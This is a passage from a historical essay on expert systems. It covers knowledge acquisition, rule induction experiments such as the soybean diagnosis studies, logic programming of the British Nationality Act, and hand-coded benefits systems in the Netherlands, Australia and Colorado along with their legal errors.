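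Expert systems also lost public funding, for reasons only loosely connected with the difficulty of turning experts' knowledge into rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the American defence research agency DARPA began in 1983. It was meant to combine expert systems with computer vision and language understanding in military machines. DARPA abandoned the flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987, and its leaders moved computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. Government budget cuts also contributed to the loss of funding.

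### Where the bottleneck did bind

Haigh attributes the collapse to more than hype. He argues that the market for expert-system software could not last because most companies struggled to build up the skills to use it. They bought software to automate expertise, then had to hire new experts to maintain it at a time when a shortage had pushed up wages. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, a number few companies could afford.

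He compares expert systems with relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Both came out of laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups with university connections sold both, but the database companies thrived. One plausible reason is that clerks fill a database as part of their ordinary work, while a knowledge base grows only when somebody stops to write rules.

Senator argues more directly for the bottleneck. He says empty shells were not a viable business because most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring and representing the knowledge, so customers wanted programs that already contained it. Harmon's figures partly support this. VP-Expert, the best-selling cheap shell, had sold some 60,000 copies, but a large share went to schools, so its sales overstate the number of working systems.

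Nokia's RFT helped engineers design radio circuits for mobile phones. Its builders wanted to collect design rules from experienced engineers and share them with less experienced ones. A prototype was relatively easy to make, but the rules were extremely difficult to update and maintain. More than a decade later, RFT's graphical screens were still in use, but the plan to automate design had failed. Nokia's CabCon, which designed cables, never got beyond limited trial use. Its rules could not produce enough of the many structures customers needed, and users found the results awkward to correct without a graphical interface.

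More rules might not have been enough for either program. Nurminen and colleagues point out that a design's goals change while the designer is working, so no list of rules written beforehand covers everything. They conclude that if-then rules were the wrong way to represent engineering knowledge.

Rules worked better in MATIAS, which assessed applications for farm loans at a Finnish bank. The regulations, including those on state subsidies, were complicated, but most of what the program needed was already written down. Encoding it still took a few thousand rules, which were difficult to check and update. MATIAS was the only one of the eight programs in regular use that relied successfully on if-then rules. Nurminen and his colleagues had built the programs they were judging and had picked ones with a long record of industrial use, so their account probably understates how often such projects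 failed.

### Absorbed into ordinary software

Some people in the industry think expert systems lost their name more than they failed. *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections from Software Memories, describes their essential technology as what is now called a rules engine, a component that keeps a company's rules, such as those for discounts or credit limits, separate from the rest of a program. Senator adds that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. The title of Phillips's thesis refers to the same habit of renaming. People in the industry told her that once a program worked, they no longer called it artificial intelligence.

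*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, with nearly all the papers dating from 1986 or later. But a published record shows only that a system was working when somebody wrote about it, and Gill's telephone calls suggest that many of these systems would not have lasted.

Counting every later rules engine as a successful expert system would also stretch the term a long way. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that a payroll program embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes, and asked whether that made it an expert system. Ordinary software took from expert systems the separation of the rules from the engine that runs them. A manager decides a discount policy or a credit limit, so nobody has to extract it from a specialist. The technique therefore worked best where there was least knowledge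 to extract, which fits the bottleneck theory rather well.

How much the bottleneck mattered depends on the kind of system. For small programs that advised on a narrow, familiar task, it mattered little once the project had begun, and the projects were more at risk from a lack of users, a sponsor or a connection to other software. Where the rules were already in writing, as with MATIAS, developers needed to question experts little for the first version and had more work checking the rules and keeping them current. Large programs whose subject kept changing, such as XCON and RFT, ran into the bottleneck mostly as a cost that recurred every year. It was probably most severe for programs meant to reproduce judgement that experts found hard to explain, but the evidence is thinnest there because companies seldom tried to build them.

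## Could the rules be learned from examples instead?

Experts can make judgements they cannot explain, so several research groups collected cases with known answers and had a computer work out rules that fitted them, a method called rule induction. Feigenbaum's group was among the first to try it, with META-DENDRAL.

META-DENDRAL produced rules about which bonds break when a mass spectrometer bombards a molecule. Its builders gave it compounds with known structures and the spectrum of each. For every peak in a spectrum, the program listed the breaks that could have produced a fragment of that weight. It then searched for features of the surrounding atoms that regularly accompanied a break, starting with general descriptions and adding detail while the fit improved. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and narrowed those that predicted breaks the spectra did not show. For one family of steroids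 it inferred 33 rules.

No chemist had to state those rules, but chemists had supplied the terms for describing an atom, such as its element and its number of neighbours. They had also supplied a rough theory of plausible breaks, which kept the search manageable. META-DENDRAL also had the advantage that its examples came from an instrument, whereas in most fields where companies wanted expert systems, the examples were decisions people had made.

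### Growing a decision tree

The best-known induction program of the period was ID3, which the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote in the late 1970s and applied to chess endgames. It turns a table of decided cases into a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

In this invented example, a grower wants to tell apart two soybean diseases, powdery mildew and downy mildew, and has records of eight plants that a specialist has diagnosed.

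| Plant | Leaf spots | Rainfall | Temperature | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Low | Warm | Powdery |
| 2 | No | Normal | Cool | Powdery |
| 3 | No | Normal | Warm | Powdery |
| 4 | Yes | Low | Cool | Powdery |
| 5 | Yes | Normal | Warm | Downy |
| 6 | Yes | Normal | Cool | Downy |
| 7 | Yes | Normal | Warm | Downy |
| 8 | Yes | Normal | Cool | Downy |

ID3 begins with the question that does most to separate the diagnoses. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. If a share p of the plants has one disease and the rest have the other,

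entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when all the plants have the same disease and 1 when the group splits evenly, as these eight do.

Asking about leaf spots divides the plants into two groups. The three without spots all have powdery mildew, so their entropy is 0. Of the five with spots, one has powdery mildew and four have downy mildew, so their entropy is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72. Weighting each group by its size gives an average entropy of 3/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45. The question reduces the entropy from 1 to 0.45, and this reduction of 0.55 is its information gain.

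The same sum gives 0.31 for rainfall and 0 for temperature, so ID3 asks about leaf spots first. It then repeats the calculation for the five plants with spots, and rainfall separates them completely. The finished tree amounts to three rules:

- IF there are no leaf spots, THEN powdery mildew
- IF there are leaf spots and rainfall is low, THEN powdery mildew
- IF there are leaf spots and rainfall is normal, THEN downy mildew

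The middle rule rests on plant 4 alone, so if the specialist misdiagnosed that plant, the rule repeats the mistake. The gain calculation also doesn't distinguish useful questions from useless ones that happen to fit the examples. If the grower had included the plant's number as a column, it would have had the highest possible gain, 1, because each number goes with exactly one diagnosis, but it would not have helped diagnose plant 9.

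Software companies soon sold induction tools to people who were not programmers. *Machine Learning* lists Expert-Ease, 1st-Class and VP-Expert among the early commercial ones. Expert-Ease ran on a personal computer and could handle about 250 to 300 examples with up to 31 attributes, the columns of the table.

### Soybeans: experts' rules against induced rules

In an experiment published in 1980, Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky at the University of Illinois tested how well rules learned from examples performed against rules obtained from experts. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the resulting program, PLANT/ds, and its test results. The program covered 17 common soybean diseases and had two separate sets of rules for diagnosing them. The researchers wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions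 of how they made diagnoses. A learning program derived the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

The experts' rules gave significant evidence 80 per cent of the weight and confirmatory evidence 20 per cent. The rule for powdery mildew had three significant conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. Its confirmatory conditions were below-normal rainfall and normal or above-normal temperature.

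A plant that meets every condition for powdery mildew except the one on rainfall scores 1 on the significant part and 0.5 on the confirmatory part, for a total of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In the paper's example, the same plant scored 0.79 on the rule for downy mildew. PLANT/ds ignored scores below 0.65 and listed any disease within 0.2 of the leader as an alternative, so it would diagnose powdery mildew and list downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew had been on the lower surface, the plant would have met only two of the three significant conditions for powdery mildew. The score would have fallen to about 0.63, just under the threshold, and the program would have dropped that diagnosis.

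The induced rules looked different because the learning program searched for combinations of conditions that fitted the cases of one disease and excluded the others. For purple seed stain, it produced two alternative sets of conditions. One set had eight conditions, including purple seeds. The other required only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, so PLANT/ds could diagnose purple seed stain even if no one had observed purple seeds.

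Both sets of rules then diagnosed the same 340 test cases.

| | Experts' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease listed, first or as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules put the right disease first in about 332 cases and the experts' rules in about 244. In most of the cases the experts' rules got wrong, the right disease was still on their list. The experts had evidently described the relevant symptoms fairly well but had not given enough information to rank one disease above another.

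Michalski and colleagues chose the thresholds and the method of combining evidence by experiment, separately for each set of rules. If they used the 340 test cases for this, both scores are somewhat too high. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched a pathologist's, so the induced rules reproduced specialists' decisions better than rules based on the specialists' own account of how they decided.

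### Doubts about the data

Other researchers later reused the soybean cases, which were by then in a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. One of these researchers, Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, found contradictions in the cases. Bloedorn passed on Edwards's notes and letters in *Soybean data explanation* (1992).

According to Edwards, the 1980 paper used 15 diseases, 290 learning cases and 340 test cases. The file from Irvine had the right number of cases for each disease, and 35 attributes. Michalski's group sent her another file, but it had 50 attributes and only 17 cases of each disease, so it was plainly not the original either. In the Irvine file, 144 of the 340 test plants had a normal stem but had "lodged", or fallen over. Another 39 had a canker colour but no stem cankers.

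Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no" in the lodging column. Swapping them back removed all 144 contradictions and created only four new ones, in plants that the file had listed with a normal stem and no lodging. An error like this harms experts' rules more than induced ones. A program trained on examples that all have the swapped codes learns the swapped pattern, but an expert's rule tests for the real symptom and so matches the wrong plants. Among the expert rules, only the one for brown stem rot depended on lodging. After Edwards corrected the contradictions, the rules wrongly suggested that disease 73 fewer times.

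She also doubted two of the experts' rules as printed. One required below-normal rainfall for Rhizoctonia root rot, although all ten test plants with the disease had grown in above-normal rainfall. The other required normal or higher rainfall for Phyllosticta leaf spot, while the induced rule required normal or lower, and the two files gave conflicting evidence about which was right. When she applied some of the experts' rules by hand, she could not reproduce the published results, even for brown stem rot.

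These faults weaken the comparison, but the induced rules were probably still better, though by an uncertain margin. The two doubtful rules concern diseases with only 20 test cases between them, while the gap between the two sets of rules was about 88 cases. The wrong suggestions of brown stem rot would have changed the first-choice score only where they ranked above the right disease. Edwards also suspected that her file was not the one Michalski and Chilausky had used.

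### What people still supplied

Before the program could learn from examples of soybean plants, somebody had to decide how to describe a plant. PLANT/ds used 41 descriptors, such as the time of year, the condition of the seeds and the colour of any canker. The team chose descriptors that a grower could judge in the field without a microscope or training in plant pathology. They also listed the permitted values of each and kept distinctions only where they might change a diagnosis. "Condition of leaves" could be just "normal" or "abnormal", while "leaf spots" could be absent, present, or present with or without yellow halos.

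The team also had to record how the descriptors were related. If the leaves were normal, questions about leaf spots did not apply. August had to count as close to September, so a plant that fell ill slightly early would still partly match a rule. Pathologists had diagnosed every learning case, and the researchers set the scores below which the program would give no diagnosis.

Ben-David and Mandel (1995) pointed out in *Classification Accuracy* that the learning program also contained prior knowledge from experts, so in their view the soybean experiment had compared experts' rules with a mixture of experts' knowledge and learning. Getting the descriptors was still knowledge acquisition, but experts could supply them more easily than rules. A pathologist can usually say that mildew matters, even without being able to say exactly how much weight to put on it.

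### Bloomfield and Michie

Brian Bloomfield of the Open University argued in *Capturing expertise by rule induction* (*The Knowledge Engineering Review*, 1986) that the difficulty had moved to choosing the examples and the attributes. Experts can easily supply some examples of their decisions, but a useful set also has to cover the unusual cases. An expert who can't say what the expertise consists of may not know which cases are missing.

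Bloomfield thought the attributes were perhaps the most crucial input, and Expert-Ease could not help anyone choose them. He borrowed an example from John Fox, another critic of induction. If every patient in a set of records has a different age, age will separate the diagnoses perfectly even if it is medically irrelevant, much as the plant number would in the mildew table. An expert would notice an absurd attribute but might accept a useless one that seemed plausible.

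Bloomfield showed what a missing attribute does by giving Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each with its X and Y values and a note of whether it lay on the line Y = X. The rule is that a point lies on the line if X equals Y, but the program could only compare X or Y with a fixed number. It therefore divided the graph into rectangular blocks of "yes" and "no" and gave each new point the answer of the block it fell into. More examples would have made the blocks smaller but would not have produced the rule.

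Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and the Slovenian computer scientist Ivan Bratko replied in the same issue with *Some comments on rule induction*. They said that experts' ability to supply suitable examples was "not an assumption, but a regular empirical finding". They cited a 1976 soybean test in which rules that experts wrote were 83 per cent accurate and rules induced from the experts' examples were more than 99 per cent accurate. Michie used the term "subarticulate" for experts who decide cases better than they state rules.

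As for the graph, they answered that anyone could add an attribute recording whether X equals Y, and the program would then find the simple rule. A rule can express only what its vocabulary allows, whether a person or a program writes it. They added that induction helps experts notice missing attributes, and that newer programs could detect irrelevant ones, such as Fox's "age", given enough examples.

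Michie declared a commercial interest, as he was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease. Ben-David and Mandel's own experiment nevertheless supported his main claim, and it did not involve soybeans or rely on prior knowledge from experts. They asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers from 0 to 4 on the basis of four ratings, such as the ability to interest students. Most finished in under 20 minutes. The students then tried to write rules to reproduce their own grades, which took most of them over an hour. Of the 39 who graded the lecturers, 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction.

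For each of the 14 students, the researchers fitted several models to 70 per cent of the grades and tested them on the rest. A neural network, which adjusts many numerical weights until its output matches the examples, had an average squared error of 0.32. A simple regression formula had 0.53, and the students' own rules had 1.27. The network was more accurate than the rules for every student. Guessing the average grade every time would have given an error of about 1, so the students' rules were on average worse than that.

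Ben-David and Mandel warned against reading too much into this result. The students were not experts, the task was simple, and nobody revised the rules after seeing them fail, whereas PUFF's engineers did so repeatedly. But the result shows people applying a consistent judgement that they could not write down, even when they tried for an hour.

Bloomfield's point about attributes also stands, and the reply to his graph example partly concedes it. Someone has to think of comparing X with Y before the program can use the comparison. The students' task avoided this difficulty because the researchers had already reduced each lecturer to four ratings. Induction therefore helps most where people in a field agree on what to record but not on how to weigh it. Bloomfield advised builders to check this before they began, and to consider the consequences of a wrong classification. With ripple-down rules,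 the expert instead chooses the feature that matters each time the system gets a case wrong.

### Fewer rules, similar accuracy

Patient records were a harder test of induction than soybean data, because patients with the same recorded symptoms often had different outcomes. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) describes a test on records from a cancer institute in Ljubljana. The researchers learned rules from a random 70 per cent of the patients in each of three fields, tested them on the other 30 per cent, and repeated this four times. They then kept only the most representative rule for each diagnosis.

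| | Patients | All rules | One rule per diagnosis | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease of the lymph system | 148 | 81% (37 conditions) | 82% (10 conditions) | 85% (estimate) |
| Return of breast cancer | 286 | 60% (160 conditions) | 68% (7 conditions) | 64% |
| Site of the original tumour | 339 | 39% (551 conditions) | 29% (112 conditions) | 42% |

For breast cancer, a set of rules with seven conditions predicted better than one with 160. Many of the discarded conditions had probably fitted accidents of the learning cases, as conditions based on plant numbers would. For tumours, where the program had to choose among 22 possible sites, the cut removed too much. A milder cut, which removed only rules based on a single patient, raised accuracy to 41 per cent.

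The breast cancer figures are less impressive than they look. The cancer did not return in 201 of the 286 patients, so a program that always predicted "no return" would have been right 70 per cent of the time, more often than either the rules or the doctors. The records also differed from the soybean diagnoses, because they showed what had happened to each patient within five years rather than what a specialist had decided. The program was therefore predicting an outcome, as many learned systems in government do, rather than imitating an expert.

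Rule induction gradually merged with statistics. Kalkanis and Conroy trace automated induction to statistical pattern recognition in the early 1950s, and say that artificial intelligence researchers added rules that people could read. Later researchers gave up much of that readability for accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the random forest in 2001, which builds hundreds of decision trees from random samples of the cases and takes a majority vote. Langley and Simon's *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* had already reviewed rule induction and neural networks in 1995 as alternative ways to automate building knowledge bases. Large neural networks have since removed much of the need to choose descriptors by hand, because they can learn from raw text or images. The University of Maryland's *SoyAI puts instant diagnostic power in soybean farmers' hands* describes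 an app that identifies eight soybean diseases and disorders from a photograph, so users don't have to fill in a list of 41 descriptors. Its developers ran short of examples, because nobody had collected the thousands of photographs of each disease that they needed to train it.

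## How did expert systems come to apply the law in government?

Builders of expert systems could induce rules from decided cases or interview an expert who could explain them. The law seemed to offer an easier source, because legislators had already written the rules down. Statutes list the conditions for citizenship or a benefit, often in something close to if-then form. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) argued in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that the difficulty of eliciting knowledge was "almost entirely absent" in this field, since even where a statute leaves a gap, records show how courts have filled it.

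They worked at Imperial College London with Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming. Logic programmers write statements of logic, usually in the language Prolog, and the computer derives what follows from them.

### Putting an Act of Parliament into rules

The British Nationality Act 1981 created several new classes of citizenship and was controversial. The team chose it partly because it was fairly self-contained and too new for the courts to have interpreted it. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into rules without expert legal help. The full translation came to about 500 rules, and by December the team had about 150 of them running on a microcomputer.

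Under section 1(1), people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force are British citizens if either parent was a citizen or "settled" in the country when they were born. In paraphrase, the program's rule reads:

> IF a person was born in the United Kingdom,
> and the date of birth was 1 January 1983 or later,
> and the person had a qualifying parent on that date,
> THEN the person became a British citizen on that date under section 1(1).

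Two more rules define a qualifying parent, one for parents who are citizens and one for parents who are settled. The program also needed rules for facts the Act leaves unstated, such as that a mother is a parent.

In the team's example, a user asks whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen in January 1984. The program works backwards from that goal, as MYCIN did, and prompts the user for the name of Peter's father. A user who types "why" sees the chain of rules behind the question. The father, William, had been a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies on 31 December 1982, with the right to live in Britain under an earlier immigration law. The new Act had therefore made him a British citizen, so Peter was a citizen from birth.

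Even with the text, the team worked by trial and error, as PUFF's engineers had. Their first rule concluded only that somebody was a citizen. But section 1(3) applies only to people who are not already citizens under section 1(1) or 1(2), so the conclusions had to include the section and the date. The team also had to change the rules about parents. A man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and a later marriage could make a child legitimate, so the program had to establish who was a parent on a given date. Once there were hundreds of rules, whether such a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

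Section 1(2), which covers newborn babies found abandoned, was harder. Such a baby counts as born in the country to a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, so if the parents were unknown, the program would find no qualifying parent and deny the baby citizenship, the opposite of the Act's purpose. The team rewrote the rule so that an unknown parent counted in the baby's favour, and the program asked about the parents' status only when both had been identified. The Act implies that such a baby is a citizen from birth, but nobody knows the exact date of birth, so the team dated citizenship from the day the baby was found.

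### "Settled" and "good character"

The program replaced each legal term with its definition until it reached terms that the Act does not define. "Settled" goes one step further, because section 50 defines it:

> IF a person is ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom,
> and immigration law sets no limit on how long the person may stay,
> THEN the person is settled there.

An official can look up the second condition, but "ordinarily resident" needs interpretation. In a case about student grants, the Court of Appeal held that overseas students who had come to Britain to study were not ordinarily resident there. In December 1982 the House of Lords, interpreting the same phrase, held that they could be.

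The Act requires people applying for naturalisation to be of "good character" but never defines the term. The team had the program assume that such terms applied and say so in its answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This is honest, but it leaves the difficult question to the user. As an alternative, the team mentioned writing rules of thumb based on earlier cases, which would give more definite answers but could not cover every case.

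Legal philosophers call this property of words open texture, meaning that nobody can fix in advance how a term will apply to every new case. Friedrich Waismann coined the term, and H. L. A. Hart brought it into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but its wording alone does not settle whether it excludes a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought that most terms have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of doubt.

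Discretion was a different obstacle because the program could record a discretionary decision but could not make one. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State to extend a time limit from twelve months to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another for the extension, which added the condition that the Secretary of State had decided to allow it.

### Leith's attack and the reply

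Philip Leith, who had written his doctoral thesis on the subject and moved to a law school in Belfast, attacked the work in a 1986 article, *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The argument reached *The Guardian*. Leith (2010) restated his case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*.

Leith denied that the law has a fixed core of meaning that someone could find and write down as rules. Lawyers on opposing sides argue for different readings, and which one wins depends on the context and the judge. He blamed Hart for encouraging the idea that most law is agreed, and thought it absurd to imagine two users of expert systems waving rival printouts at a judge. His and John Morison's interviews with barristers partly support him. The barristers valued knowing how to move a case along more than knowing the legal rules. But one who specialised in licensing said that earlier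 cases had defined every word of the statute.

Barristers mostly see disputes that somebody thought worth fighting, but a benefits office handles many claims in which nobody questions the rule. The barristers' evidence is therefore a poor guide to routine administration. The licensing barrister's remark is more damaging to the Imperial College project. It shows how much of an established statute's meaning can lie outside its text, whereas the team had deliberately picked an Act without case law.

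Sergot and colleagues had said that they were only applying rules mechanically to individual cases, not trying to simulate legal reasoning. The group answered more fully in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), arguing that a program with a single fixed interpretation can help with the routine administration of complicated law, but that advising citizens or testing proposed legislation calls for a program that can hold several conflicting interpretations. This concedes a good deal to Leith. If an agency's program contains only the agency's reading of the law, claimants who read the law differently have to discover the difference and argue their case elsewhere.

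The Nationality Act program was never meant for daily use. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a review by the European computational law research project COHUBICOL, classes it as a proof of concept. Leith regards the whole movement as a funding bubble that burst. Kowalski says on his web page that logic programming has arguably been the dominant way of representing legal documents in AI and law research. Both could be right, because that research community is small.

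### Into the benefits office

Governments had good reason to want more consistent decisions. Fremont (1994), in *Computerized Administrative Decision Making and Fundamental Rights*, cites an official inquiry that put mistaken payments by Canada's unemployment insurance scheme at $120 million in 1986. The inquiry attributed 20 per cent of these payments to clerical mistakes and 15 per cent to wrong decisions by staff. Fremont still considered law one of the hardest fields for expert systems, because of terms such as "reasonable" and because two lawyers seldom reason the same way, even in a simple case. He knew of three legal expert systems built in Canada, and no agency or company used any of them.

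According to Jörgen Svensson, several studies in the 1980s found that a system called Tessec could improve decisions on general assistance, the Dutch benefit of last resort. Municipalities did not adopt it, and its development stopped. In the 1990s a Dutch software company produced MR-ABW for the same benefit, and about a fifth of municipalities adopted it. An official answered its questions on screen, and the program showed intermediate conclusions and drafted a report and the decision letter.

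Meanwhile, the Ministry of Planning had built IHS, which decided claims for help with housing costs. It handled 75 per cent of application forms with no human involvement. For the rest, an official supplied particular facts, but the program still wrote the letter, and nobody read it before it went out.

Marga Groothuis, a lawyer at Leiden University, tested whether the two systems produced lawful decisions. She drew up a checklist of everything the law required of each kind of decision, covering its content, its wording and the procedure behind it. She then compared the full files of randomly chosen decisions with the checklist. Groothuis and Svensson (2000) first published the results for MR-ABW in *Expert System Support and Juridical Quality*, and Groothuis (2006) describes both studies in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*.

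| | Housing assistance (IHS) | General assistance (MR-ABW) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions examined | 200 of 1,031,000 | 30 of 1,145 |
| Errors in content | 0 | 8 |
| Errors in wording | 16 | 12 |
| Errors in procedure | 5 | 5 |
| All errors | 21 | 25 |
| Errors on tasks the system fully supported | 19 | 1 |
| Errors on tasks it partly supported | 2 | 16 |
| Errors on tasks it did not support | 0 | 8 |

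IHS got the content right in all 200 cases. Groothuis explains that the rules for calculating housing assistance are complicated but leave no room for judgement, so the program could follow them step by step. A sample of 200 with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or some 15,000 decisions in the year she studied. In three cases the program also failed to verify information as the law required, so its calculations could have used incorrect facts.

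All 16 wording errors arose because some of the program's standard paragraphs left out steps in the calculation, so the reader could not follow the reasons that Dutch law requires an agency to give for a decision. A bad standard paragraph affects more people than one official's bad explanation because it goes to every claimant in the same situation. At the rate in the sample, more than 80,000 letters in a year would have had such errors.

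Most errors with MR-ABW came from tasks that the program left to the official. Five of the eight errors in content concerned one provision, which lists circumstances that an official must consider before imposing a sanction on a claimant. The program supplied a draft text for the sanction but gave no help with the circumstances, and the officials skipped them. The only error on a fully supported task probably came from an official's wrong answer. The error deprived a parent of an allowance for people who work while bringing up a child under five.

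Groothuis concluded that errors arise especially where a system offers limited support, because users rely on it too much and stop using their own knowledge. The MR-ABW results fit that conclusion, though they come from 30 decisions in one municipality. The IHS results don't fit it, since 19 of the 21 errors occurred on fully supported tasks. But IHS did nearly all the work itself, so most errors were bound to occur on those tasks. A fair comparison would need the number of tasks and errors at each level of support. Neither study included decisions officials made without software, so they don't show whether the programs improved decisions or made them worse.

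de Bruin, Prakken and Svensson (2003) followed up the problem of reliance. They identified five possible causes of wrong decisions that lie in the interaction between a program and its user, even when the knowledge base and the reasoning are sound, and looked for them in another small study of a Dutch municipality. An agency that tests only its rules would miss all five.

### Veterans' claims in Australia

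Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs introduced an expert system for disability claims in 1994. The hard question in these claims is whether military service caused the illness. The same year, Australia set up the Repatriation Medical Authority, a panel of medical experts that publishes binding lists of the factors that can connect a disease with service, such as having smoked a stated quantity of cigarettes before the disease began. The panel had in effect done the knowledge acquisition. The program took an official through questions to establish whether a listed factor was present, and the official made the decision.

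The department reported that it was deciding about 30 per cent more claims a year with about 30 per cent fewer staff, which works out at roughly 85 per cent more claims per employee. These figures don't measure whether the decisions were right. The medical lists came into use at about the same time as the software and probably account for some of the gain.

Centrelink, the agency that then paid most Australian benefits, had less success with Edge, an expert system for family payments. It abandoned the project in 2003 after about A$64 million of spending. The Australian National Audit Office examined the project in a 2005 report.

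### From the caseworker to the system designer

In 2002 two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, asked how such systems affected officials' discretion. Their article, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, starts from an argument the American political scientist Michael Lipsky made in 1980. Lipsky called teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers street-level bureaucrats, and argued that they make much of public policy through their decisions about individuals.

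Bovens and Zouridis described how computers changed decision-making in the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. At first officials used their own judgement on each file. Later they became "screen-level" bureaucrats, who typed facts into a program that guided the decision. Eventually the computer decided ordinary cases alone, and the remaining staff built and managed the system or answered questions from the public. Discretion had passed to the people who turned the law into software, because they chose between possible readings of a provision and decided which facts the program would ask for. Bovens and Zouridis accepted that this made the application of the law more uniform, but they worried about fairness in difficult cases and about designers making what amounted to legal rules without a legislature's authority.

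In the Nationality Act program, the team treated an abandoned baby as a citizen from the date it was found, because that was simpler to program. The same choice by an official would have affected one child, but a working system would have applied it to every abandoned baby.

Student grants and traffic fines are unusually well suited to full automation, so they can't show that other agencies will automate fully too. MR-ABW, for instance, only assisted officials at their screens. The sanction errors also suggest that officials can stop using their discretion without anyone else taking it over. Officials still had the power and the duty to consider a claimant's circumstances, but the designers had left out the question of circumstances without deciding that they were irrelevant.

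### Twenty-seven principles

*Automated assistance in administrative decision-making*, a notice from the Council of Australasian Tribunals, announced an issues paper on what it called a recent trend towards expert systems in government. Australian law had already begun to accommodate such systems. Since 2001, for example, social security legislation had treated a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision by the head of the department.

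The Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on administrative law, published its report on the subject in November 2004, with 27 principles for agencies to follow. Under the most important ones, a program should generally make a decision by itself only where the law leaves the official no discretion, and agencies should not automate the exercise of discretion. A program may help an official who has discretion, but it should not push the official towards a particular result. The Council also wanted legislation to authorise any program that makes decisions itself. Agencies should make sure that their systems' rules match current law and that the systems record how they reached each decision, so that officials can give reasons for it and a tribunal can review it.

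Under these principles, the Dutch housing calculations would qualify for full automation. MR-ABW would be doubtful even as an aid, because it gave officials a ready-made sanction to impose but left out the questions that might have led them to withhold it.

A rule with an open-textured term, such as "ordinarily resident", may appear to involve no discretion, because the official is judging whether a condition holds, which is not quite the same as choosing between outcomes that the law permits. A designer can then replace the term with something a computer can count, such as 183 days a year in the country. The program will run without human judgement, but only because the designer has already made the judgement for every future case.

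The Council's principles were non-binding advice to agencies. They did not prevent Robodebt, the unlawful automated debt scheme that Centrelink began about a decade later.

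## What has gone wrong when official rules were coded by hand?

Governments still rely heavily on hand-coded systems. In 2023, Australian researchers asked 206 New South Wales departments and agencies which automated decision systems they used or planned to use. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77 replied and that 46 of these listed 136 systems in total. The agencies classified 99 systems by technology and could choose more than one type for each. They listed 45 as structured decision tools, which mostly lead an official through set steps, 24 as fully automated and rule-based, and only 18 as tools for assessing risk or making predictions. The counts are rough, because most agencies did not reply and one agency might report as a single system what another would split into several. But hand-written rules seem to be much more common in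 that government than formulas fitted to past data.

Hand-coded systems have failed in four main ways. Programmers have misread the law, or have correctly coded a policy that was unlawful. Agencies have failed to update programs after the law changed. And some programs have handled ordinary cases properly but given officials no way to deal with unusual ones. Better knowledge acquisition would have prevented only some of these failures.

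### Colorado: rules that did not match the law

In September 2004 Colorado began using a new program, CBMS, to work out who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Its design resembled MYCIN's. State employees entered the policies in "decision tables", and a contractor, EDS, built a "rules engine" to apply them.

The engine worked, but many of the rules were wrong. In the 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process*, Citron counted more than 900 incorrect rules that programmers had put into the tables by April 2007, or nearly one a day. She relied on the notes the state issued when it updated the tables, so her count leaves out any errors that nobody had noticed.

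One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer on the basis of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third refused food stamps to people with past drug problems, although they were eligible under Colorado law. Some mistakes favoured claimants, as when the program gave food stamps to college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

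The state auditor found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications and 41 per cent of a sample of Medicaid cases. Some of these errors may have been caseworkers' mistakes rather than coding errors. The federal government demanded repayment of overpaid food stamps, and an appeals board set the amount at about $10.9 million.

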